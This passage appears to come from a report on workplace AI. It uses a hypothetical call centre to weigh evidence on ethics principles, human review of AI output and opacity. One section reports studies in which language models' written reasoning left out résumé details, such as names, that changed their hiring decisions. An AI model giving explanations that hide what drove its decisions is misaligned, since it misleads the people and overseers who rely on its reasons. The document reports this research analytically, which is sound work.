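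This is the best business reason for a real limit, and it would hold even for an employer with no moral interest in its staff. But the return depends on how much the company still needs from its workers. A reputation for keeping promises could be worth a lot while 300 agents are using and correcting the drafting program. It would be worth less once only 50 agents were left and the program needed few corrections, and an employer that accepted the limit only for profit would then have reason to drop it.

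## The charge that written principles change nothing, and the evidence on it

The moral argument and the business case both assume that an employer who publishes a principle will act differently because of it. Critics who speak of ethics washing doubt this. If they are right, the call centre could publish all six common principles and keep running its scoring program exactly as before.

### How the argument runs

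Critics object first that the principles use words whose meaning is disputed. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued principles for AI, many of which rely on words such as "fairness" and "dignity", about which people can sincerely and reasonably disagree. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that guidelines were converging on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but differed on what these meant and how to apply them.

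Suppose the call centre's evening shift takes most of the calls about power cuts, which run long. The company could apply one threshold to every agent, or it could compare agents only with others who take similar calls. It could call either method fair, though under a single threshold the evening shift would get most of the warnings. A fairness principle that permits both methods doesn't prevent the company from doing anything it wanted to do.

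More precise wording would not solve the problem of enforcement. Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine, where similar principles have guided practice for decades. Doctors share the aim of protecting patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first. They can draw on centuries of professional standards, which the profession has revised after its worst scandals. Ethics committees and licensing boards turn general principles into detailed rules and punish people who break them. AI developers need no licence, and their main duty is to their company's shareholders. Bad publicity may restrain a company, but in Mittelstadt's view only while the public remembers it. Call-centre managers also need no licence to buy a scoring program or use it to discipline people.

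Principles without enforcement could even do harm if they took the place of law. Mittelstadt argues that companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies are the buyers and university ethics labs the suppliers. The claim that principles displace law is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the laws that governments would have passed if companies had published nothing.

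Finally, the critics say that principles don't change who holds power. In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani argues that talk of ethics turns political issues into technical ones and collective issues into individual duties. At the call centre, management would write the principles, interpret them and judge whether it had followed them. Agents could quote the principles but would have no more control over the threshold than before.

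Some principles avoid some of these objections. The American rule against relying solely on AI for significant employment decisions clearly forbids a specific practice, but compliance is voluntary.

### Ethics bashing

The critics' argument is itself a moral one, since they think it wrong for companies to have this much unaccountable power. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is increasing but objects to dismissing ethics along with it, which Bietti calls "ethics bashing". People who do this treat ethics as a public relations exercise, a rival to political organising, or theory with no bearing on practical problems. Bietti defends ethics as a way to examine which policies are justified, including whether a company should regulate itself at all.

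This defence applies more to moral argument than to published principles. An agent can use Anderson's account of arbitrary power to criticise the company's ethics statement, and Bietti would count that as ethics. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can obscure people's responsibility for the values built into it.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

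Whether a written code changes decisions is partly an empirical question. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer.

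The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other group that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from ethical questions that programmers had posted online, and four from an earlier study of business ethics. In one scenario, a developer must choose between copying data onto a personal hard drive to continue work at home and staying late at the office.

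Seeing the code made no significant difference to the answers of either students or professionals in any of the 11 scenarios. In the hard drive scenario, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it. The results were the same without the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page that introduced the company.

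This result is narrower than critics of AI principles might like. Participants said what they would do in imaginary cases, where following the code required no sacrifice and breaking it carried no penalty. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with no mention of ethics.

In the scenario about collecting users' data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose the first option, against 44% of those who did not. Among professionals the figures were 31% and 39%. A real difference of that size would matter, but the groups were small enough to differ that much by chance, and a few such gaps are to be expected among 22 comparisons. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest effect. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people made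 fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

One of the study's side results may be more useful to an employer. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software cheated emissions tests, said they would write software to cheat a test. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to do so. A memorable case may guide people better than a general principle, but students who follow such scandals may already care more about ethics.

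### What happens inside organisations

A company can do much more with a code than show it to people once. The researcher Stephanie Kelley interviewed 49 people who worked with AI at 24 banks in 11 countries. All the banks had adopted AI principles. Kelley mainly concluded that principles alone do not keep organisations from ethical blunders, according to the Smith School of Business's *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. Kelley also identified 11 conditions that seemed to help, including training, support from managers, a way to report problems, enforcement and measurement.

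Few of the banks had made much progress on the more demanding of these conditions. Only three interviewees said their employer measured whether people followed the principles, about a quarter of the organisations used audits, and nobody knew of a reward for following them. Almost all the interviewees would have reported a deliberate breach to a whistleblower line, but they knew of no formal way to report an accidental one. This gap would matter at the call centre, where the most likely harm to agents is accidental, such as a program misinterpreting a regional accent.

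Kelley's findings are about what employees believed would help, and the study did not measure anyone's conduct. Kelley found many of those employees through the people in charge of AI ethics at each bank. But Kelley notes that most research on general codes of business conduct has found that they change behaviour, so the ACM experiment is a poor reason to give up on written rules altogether.

More recent interviews suggest that the difficulties continue. In June 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics, a British body that promotes ethical standards in business, and Acteon, which designs workplace training, published interviews with senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology. CHECKpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports that some organisations had no clear way to check how their people used AI, and that some leaders said adoption seemed more important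 than responsible use. A common complaint was that employers put too little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI's outputs. A supervisor without that training could approve a faulty score and believe they had exercised human oversight.

Many employees have never heard of any AI principles at work. *Ethics at Work* (2025), from the Institute of Business Ethics, surveyed more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries. Only 30% knew of dedicated AI ethics guidelines, with a range from 17% in Japan to 68% in India, while 71% knew of written standards of ethical conduct in general. Most workers therefore could not cite AI guidelines in an argument with their manager. Some of the people who had not heard of guidelines presumably worked for employers that had none, so the 30% figure doesn't show how often companies publish principles and then neglect them.

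Bad faith is only one possible reason for the gap between principle and conduct. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, a field where people can be expected to care about doing good. They found that sincere people still narrowed, postponed or dropped some ethical concerns because their profession and institution shaped what they saw as a problem and what they could do about it. A call-centre manager whose job is to shorten queues might similarly attribute a low score to the agent and never ask whether the program was at fault.

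Competition may also weaken principles that a company once took seriously. Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that pressure to release products can strip ethics reviewers of influence while their committees and policies remain in place. It relies only on public documents and reports, which are weak evidence of how companies make decisions internally. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) reports a similar gap between rhetoric and practice at four chatbot makers. Both studies concern companies that build AI, so they offer only indirect evidence about employers that use it on their staff.

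### Why companies publish principles

Companies' adoption of AI principles appears to depend on whom they are trying to hire, which would be odd if principles were only a way to calm regulators. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, searched for AI principles at more than 8,700 companies between 2018 and 2022 and found 125 sets. They compared these with the companies' job advertisements, research publications and patents.

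For each unit increase in Ahmed and Jia's measure of job postings for AI researchers, a company's odds of having principles were 22% higher. The link was strongest for deep learning, where specialists were scarcest. Companies with more AI patents were no more likely to have principles, which counts against the idea that any company heavily involved in AI will end up writing some. Ahmed and Jia conclude that AI scientists care about responsible AI and have enough bargaining power to make employers commit to it.

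Ahmed and Jia measured whether companies published principles, not whether they kept them. Their explanation is also awkward for people-first principles, because a company that needs scarce deep-learning specialists has a reason to publish what those specialists want to read, and they may care more about military uses or racial bias than about call-centre bonuses. The call-centre agents scored by the software are much easier to replace, so they have less power to demand a principle or make the company keep it.

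### The Business Roundtable pledge

An older pledge allows a better test, because researchers could compare companies that signed it with similar companies, both before and after the signing. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 signatories promised to serve employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Business Roundtable (2021) still described the statement as a pledge to run companies for the long-term benefit of all these groups.

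*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared the records of breaking federal law of 141 listed companies that had signed with those of 3,961 that had not. It gave more weight to the non-signatories that most resembled the signatories in size, growth, profitability and other respects. Most of the labour violations it counted were breaches of workplace safety and pay rules.

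Signatories were 14.3 percentage points more likely than comparable companies to have committed a labour violation in 2018 or 2020, and they did not improve relative to those companies after signing. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but adding data from 2017 and 2021 did not change the result. Tyler Wry of the Wharton School found that signatories were more likely than other big companies to lay off staff in the pandemic's first months, according to Penn Today.

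Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using commercial ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Signatories already had higher scores for their treatment of employees in 2019, and signing predicted further improvement in the following years.

The two pairs of researchers disagree largely because they measured different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored the signatories above their peers, but they argue that the scores mainly reflect how much a company discloses. A company could raise its score by publishing a longer report on its staff policies. Violation records are harder to improve through public relations, so they are better evidence of conduct. But inspectors miss some violations, and an employer can obey every labour law while refusing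 to train or consult anyone.

Even if the ESG scores are accurate, they do not show that signing changed anything. Dammann and Lawrence treat the statement as a signal. An executive who signs without meaning it runs a greater risk of public shaming later, so sincere executives are more likely to sign. On this view, the signature helps investors identify companies that treat their employees better, but those companies would have treated them just as well without signing.

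Raghunandan and Rajgopal report that the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that almost none of the chief executives who signed the statement had asked their boards to approve it. This suggests that the signatories did not think it changed their company's purpose. In a later paper, described by Fortune (2021), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined bylaws, directors' pay policies and other documents at 136 signatory companies to see whether they matched the new purpose. The Business Roundtable strongly objected to their method.

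The pledge was broader than most people-first principles and was not about AI. A precise rule about human review might do better. But the signatories made a public promise under their own names, with journalists and academics watching, and the best available measure shows no improvement in how often they broke labour law.

### How principles could matter later

Defenders of principles can accept most of this evidence but reply that it concerns the wrong kind of effect. In their view, a principle changes things when someone else turns it into a law, a contract or an objection that a manager has to answer.

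Mittelstadt concedes that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to binding regulation. The European Union has since passed the AI Act, but legislators may have acted because of scandals or public pressure rather than the principles.

Contracts are another route. The call centre's union could copy the company's promise of human review into a collective agreement, or the energy supplier could make it a condition of renewing the contract. Outsiders do use published commitments to put pressure on companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2025), a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental conduct, brings together investors and campaigners who press technology companies for stronger AI policies and more disclosure. This is evidence of pressure, but not yet of any benefit to workers.

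A company's principles can give its reviewers a standard for testing a system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors check whether a system complies with the company's declared principles before the company starts using it. An auditor at the call centre could compare the scores of agents with different accents and object to the program's launch because the company had promised fairness. Management would still decide whether to act on the objection.

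Google provides the clearest case of a company giving up potential business over its principles. In October 2018 it withdrew from consideration for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, saying the work conflicted with the AI principles it had recently introduced. Ahmed and Jia connect the decision to employees' protests over an earlier military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google may also have had other reasons, but the principles gave the protesters a standard to hold their employer to.

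Those employees also had skills that Google's rivals badly wanted. A call centre agent who refused to accept a warning based on a score could quote the company's principles just as accurately, but the company could still dismiss and replace the agent. The agent's objection would need the backing of a union, a contract or a law to have the same effect.

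## Unpredictable systems: whether human review makes them fit for work

To address concerns about AI mistakes, people-first statements usually promise that a person will check the AI's work. This protects an agent or a customer only if the reviewer notices the mistakes. Researchers have tested this many times and found that reviewers notice mistakes less reliably than most published principles imply.

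### Why capable systems surprise their users

The call centre drafts replies with a language model, which builds each reply one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random from the most likely candidates. Two customers who ask the same question can therefore get different answers, and the model may pass a test one day and fail it the next.

An AI system can also do well at one task and badly at another that looks equally hard to a person. The program might explain a complicated solar tariff correctly and then give the wrong end date for a simple one. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, let an AI system answer only the customer-service chats it had classed as standard, which were less than 10% of the total. Monitoring software still found a request beyond the system's abilities in 44% of the chats the system handled, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic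 AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Those chats date from August 2024, and a newer model would probably manage more of them.

Conditions also change. A program that did well in a summer trial may face its first mass power cut in January. The vendor may also replace the underlying model, and even a better model can lead to worse results. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a user study in which improving the model lowered the joint performance of people and AI. One possible reason is that users learn where the old model fails and have to learn this again for the new one.

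The risk grows when the software carries out a whole task instead of writing one reply. Such systems, known as AI agents, might look up an account, recalculate a bill, pay a refund and email the customer. If a system gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, it gets all 20 right only 67% of the time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that a small mistake can cascade because AI agents act fast and across many systems. A supervisor who sees only the final email cannot tell that the program read the wrong meter at step three.

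### The limits that follow

Because the drafting program handles some kinds of enquiry better than others, the call centre should approve it for one kind at a time. It might start with meter readings and leave out disconnections until it has evidence of how well the program handles them.

That evidence has to come from a trial with the agents who will use the program, since their reactions affect the result. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a method that tests people alongside strong, mediocre and poor AI output. Its developers used it in a nursing study of 450 people and report that AI can make people perform slightly better or much worse. A trial of the software alone would miss the decline in people's performance. The call centre would also need to repeat at least part of its trial after each major vendor update.

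The company needs to be able to return the work to people if the program fails after the trial. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) recounts how Klarna, a payments company, publicised a chatbot that it said could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, and later brought human workers back into the process. A call centre that dismissed 100 agents at the end of a successful pilot could not easily do the same. The need for reversibility is therefore a reason against immediate job cuts, one that the moral arguments for people-first principles did not supply. But it only justifies delaying the cuts, because the company has much less reason to keep those agents in reserve once the program has run through two winters without trouble.

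Someone on each shift also needs the power to stop the program at once, without asking head office and without being penalized for the longer queue that follows. If an AI agent pays refunds, stopping it may come too late to prevent a wrong payment, so the company could hold each payment for a day.

Finally, the company should not blame workers for the system's errors. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used AI at work, including bank staff who had to explain loan decisions made by an automated system. They found that employers could hold workers accountable for outcomes even after the AI had taken over authority for the decisions. However, a worker who has time to read a draft and sends it unread is partly at fault. If the company allows only ten seconds per draft, the fault is mostly the company's.

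### What a reviewer catches, and what it costs

Suppose 100 of the call centre's agents try the drafting program, which writes 1,000 replies a day, and 4% of the replies are wrong. Sending a draft instead of typing a reply saves an agent two minutes, or 33.3 hours a day in total. Reading each draft takes one minute, or 16.7 hours a day in total, so review uses up half the saving. It can use up far more on other tasks. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes an expert who imagines an AI agent preparing loan documents in three minutes and a person then spending 11 hours verifying them.

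The benefit depends on how many of the 40 daily errors the reviewers notice. The table also shows what happens if the vendor improves the program until only 1% of its drafts are wrong.

| Drafts that are wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors caught per day | Errors sent to customers | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 70% | 28 | 12 | 36 minutes |
| 4% | 30% | 12 | 28 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
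| 1% | 70% | 7 | 3 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 | 5 hours 33 minutes |

With the better program, a reviewer meets an error about every 100 minutes instead of about every 25. Each error is then harder to notice, because people miss rare targets disproportionately often (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026) and their attention declines over a long watch (*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, 2026). Reviewers who caught 70% of errors before the improvement might therefore catch only 30% after it.

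Customers would still be better off, with 7 wrong replies a day instead of 12. Even without review, the improved program would send only 10. But each error caught would now take more than five hours of reading, and a manager might reasonably question whether to keep the review. Bastani and Cachon have modelled this as a problem of pay. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, so a rational employer may delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

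Growth in volume can cancel the benefit to customers of a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the call centre responded to the 1% error rate by sending 5,000 drafts a day, the program would make 50 errors a day, up from 40.

Spending one minute on every draft is therefore a poor use of the time. In the same 16.7 hours, the company could spend ten minutes on each of the 100 drafts that could do the most harm, such as replies about disconnection.

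### Trusting too much and too little

People tend to defer to automated systems and check cases less closely themselves, which researchers call automation bias. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes between failing to act because the system gave no alert and following its advice despite contrary evidence. A supervisor at the call centre might overlook an abusive call because it scored well, or issue a warning over a low-scoring call they would otherwise have judged polite.

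Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following an AI's mistakes. In an experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, though it fell less among the more experienced. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that even on questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

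But people also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants trying to detect lies were right only 76% of the time, even though they had help from a model that was right about 90% of the time. Telling them how accurate and confident the model was did not solve the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right in 75% of cases, participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one. Random overrides would have added at least three errors for each one they fixed, so the participants did better than chance, but their overrides still lowered accuracy.

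*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. An employer can't fix both problems by telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less. Reviewers need some way of knowing which of its outputs to doubt.

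### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard summary of older research, is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

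People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. A likely explanation is that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the AI.

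Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between fixed options. An agent who edits a draft is doing something closer to creating, while a supervisor who approves or rejects a warning is choosing between fixed options.

AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so there are probably more tasks now where a person makes the result worse. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks and randomly assigned them one of 13 models or no AI. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI earned an average grade of 3.52 out of 7, while people with AI averaged about 4.35, whether the model was weak or strong. The best models scored above 6 working alone, so people given those models handed in worse work than the models did.

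The participants had good reason to try harder, since a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. But they were doing short tasks, mostly for an online research platform, and were producing work with a chatbot rather than checking a finished draft. Merali's experiment therefore casts doubt on the idea that human involvement always adds quality, but it did not measure how well a trained reviewer would do.

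Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to show how a better AI could reduce joint output. In their model, a worker with limited capacity must choose between completing more projects and taking more care over each. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always helps. If the worker overrates the AI, they cut their own effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI leads to worse results. Underrating it only slows the gains. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reports a related result from a different model, where better AI leads people who are poor at checking to delegate too much.

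Models like these show that harm is possible but not how often it happens. But people do misjudge how much AI helps them. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but a worker's impression is still poor evidence of whether the tools help.

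### The Alibaba experiment

The field experiment closest to the call centre took place at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Wang and colleagues randomly divided 647 customer-service workers into two groups. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI system that handled standard chats, and they answered all other chats themselves. The other 345 answered all their chats without the system.

Customers rated standard chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when AI handled them under supervision. Those chats were about 15% shorter, and customers were not significantly more likely to come back with the same problem. Ratings rose by 0.09 points for the chats that the supervising workers answered themselves, apparently because they could give those customers more attention. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, with no significant change in quality.

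Wang and colleagues then matched chats started by the AI with similar chats handled entirely by people. The table converts their estimates of chat length from logarithms to percentages.

| Who took over from the AI, and why | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, after software flagged a request beyond the AI's ability | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
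| A worker, after software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| A worker, on their own judgement | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Human intervention in the AI's chats with customers worked when the problem was technical, although it took longer than having a person answer from the start. It largely failed once the customer was annoyed. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution, perhaps because they thought they couldn't win the customer back. Customers disliked even the chats in which no worker had to intervene, which suggests that the AI's manner bothered them more than its answers.

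The workers who stepped in on their own judgement usually did so earlier, and Wang and colleagues think this timing explains much of why their results were better. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned the timing, so the workers may have picked the chats that were easiest to put right. Still, a call centre can easily let workers take over whenever they expect a chat to go wrong.

### When review gives cover to a faulty system

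Human review can do harm even when it catches some errors, because it makes a bad system look safe enough to use. Green examined 41 policies on the human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Officials can avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions by having a person approve them without checking. The other two approaches rely on people to override algorithms wisely, which they usually fail to do. Explanations of how an algorithm works have not reliably helped them.

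Green also argues that review shifts blame onto the reviewers. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time, and police leaders had chosen to use it. The call centre's managers could do the same. When agents complained that the scoring program misunderstood regional accents, managers could reply that a supervisor checked every warning, and they could discipline that supervisor when a wrongful warning came to light.

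Green would require an institution to justify its choice of algorithm before using it, show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and then get public approval. An employer could adapt this by sharing the results of its trial with staff before deciding whether to buy. If the company thinks the scoring program makes too many mistakes to issue warnings alone, the sensible first step is to fix or drop it. Review by a supervisor should count as a remedy only after a test has shown that supervisors catch the mistakes.

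The evidence doesn't justify giving up on review. Green mentions a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Alibaba's workers maintained service quality when the AI had a technical problem. Green's argument is strongest against employers that assume review works without measuring it, and against using reviewers' approval to defend a wrong or biased system.

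### Reviewers who lose the skill

Even a good reviewer may get worse after years of using AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced software to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

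This was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall. The researchers also collected no data on the cause, according to Fortune (2025). The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way. A small study of beginners points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software later performed better when working independently.

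Research on programmers is similarly mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. The paper suggests that some people use AI to support practice and others to avoid it. The data are observational, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better while using AI, but that their ability without it afterwards is unchanged or reduced. The outcome varied considerably with how people used the AI.

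Good performance figures can hide a decline in human review. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 cancer-care staff whose hospitals had adopted AI for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and the plans looked better, but one specialist described a rusting intuition and said, "I approve too quickly." These are staff members' own impressions, and the study did not establish that patients received worse treatment.

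An employer may have little financial reason to prevent this. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that an organisation with a better routine checking system will tend to invest less in people's ability to check. Its expected costs fall, but its staff catch fewer errors if that system breaks down. At the call centre, agents hired after the drafting program arrives might never learn the tariffs well enough to notice a wrong one. The company could have everyone answer some enquiries unaided each week, which would maintain their knowledge and keep it possible to stop using the program.

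### What makes review work

Reviewers need time in proportion to what is at stake. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked AI more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some kept approving an AI agent's actions without thinking about their content, so a log of approvals is weak evidence that anyone was paying attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that oversight takes expert judgement and that someone has to design the job. At the call centre, that would mean counting review as part of an employee's workload, with breaks and a variety of tasks, instead of adding it to a full day's calls.

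Reviewers need authority as much as they need time. A supervisor can't freely reject a score if they must meet a target for warnings or defend every departure from it. Alibaba's workers, by contrast, could take over a chat without waiting for the software to raise an alarm.

Reviewers also need information that the AI lacks or has misread. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* illustrates this with a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same problem in only 8% of cases (20% of 40%). If they share a source of error, the figure is higher. A supervisor who reads the scoring program's garbled transcript will probably agree with its low score, while one who listens to the recording and asks the agent what happened may not. According to research that Green cites, making a preliminary decision before seeing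 the AI's suggestion can also help reviewers.

Finally, the company needs a record of overrides and of what happened afterwards. If supervisors overturn 2% of warnings, that could mean the program is excellent or that the supervisors aren't checking carefully. Later appeals would help the company tell which. It could also plant drafts with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch, which would replace the guesses of 70% and 30% with a measurement. But the record could also be used to monitor the reviewers. In the cancer study, only clinicians could see the log of who had changed a treatment plan and why, and the hospital kept it separate from performance data. Similarly, the call centre could show managers the totals without the names, which is enough to tell whether the review works.

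## Opaque systems: whether notice and explanation help workers

A system is opaque when the people it affects don't know how it works or why it produced a particular result. If a scoring program gets a call wrong, a supervisor who listens to the call can cancel the agent's warning. But the agent can ask for that review only if they know a program scored the call, and can argue their case only if they know what lowered the score.

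### Three sources of opacity

Agents at the call centre might not know why a call scored badly because nobody can interpret the model. A neural network turns a voice into a tone score through a very large number of small calculations, and no single calculation explains the score. The vendor might instead know how the program produces its scores but keep this secret to protect its product. Or the call centre might have the vendor's full description but never have told its agents that the program exists.

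A system can be opaque because nobody can interpret the model, because the vendor keeps its workings secret, or because the employer doesn't tell workers about it. Only the first is a technical problem. The vendor could agree to disclosure in its contract, and the employer could email workers an explanation. Using a model nobody can interpret is also partly the employer's choice, since a call centre can measure the length of calls without one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that opacity is a legal barrier to using AI models where the law requires explainable decisions, as in mortgage assessments. An employer could apply the same restriction to disciplinary decisions before any law requires it.

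### How far researchers can read a model

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside AI models. In late 2026, it can reveal parts of a large model's workings, but it can't fully and reliably explain why the model gave a particular call a low score. Some leading researchers have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic describes a similar change, from mapping models' internal mechanisms towards applying its methods to models in use.

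A language model can also write out reasons for its decision, but these may not be the reasons that produced it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models résumés with job descriptions and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed one detail at a time, such as the candidate's name, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's written reasoning cited that detail as a reason.

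In every model tested, at least one detail changed the share of candidates invited to interview by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, yet the model mentioned it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The models did cite other details that influenced them, so their written reasoning has some value. *Thought Branches* (2025) is more pessimistic, reporting that models assessing résumés virtually never mention the influence of ethnicity or gender. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may disclose more of what influences them, but an employer would have to test that before relying on it.

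The call centre could instead adapt Arcuschin and colleagues' method by having several people read the same transcript aloud, in different accents and at different speeds, and seeing which recordings score lower. The company would learn what affects the score without having to understand the network, and could tell its agents.

### What agents need to know

Under Vredenburgh's argument, the company already owes agents a general account of the program's criteria and a way to appeal. It also has to tell them that the program is in use and what data it draws on, or they won't know there is anything to ask about. When a score leads to a warning, they need the reasons for that decision too, since they can't tell from a general description whether the program garbled a transcript.

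If the call centre treats these as limits, it cannot use the program to discipline anyone until it can supply all of this. It would have to turn down a vendor that refuses to say what its program measures, so it should ask before signing the contract.

In March 2026, the British charity Privacy International published detailed recommendations of this kind in *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*. They are written mainly for gig-economy platforms, though the charity believes the core of them suits any employer that manages people with algorithms. The charity asks for a public register, in plain language, of every algorithm that affects how a company manages its workers. Each entry would give the algorithm's purpose, the source of its data and the importance of each input, which could be rated simply as high, medium or low. If an input is hard to describe in human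 terms, the company should say so, explain how it built and checks the tool, and perhaps show how similar inputs lead to different results.

The register would also cover human review, including reviewers' training and authority, the staff time available and how long a review should take. In a sample entry about closing workers' accounts, Privacy International includes the share of decisions that reviewers overturned (10%).

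For individual decisions, Privacy International wants reasons specific to the worker. A courier should learn how many deliveries the company expected on a given date and how many the courier made, not just that "your deliveries are slower than expected". The charity also thinks workers should know how common their score is and whether other people had the same technical problem.

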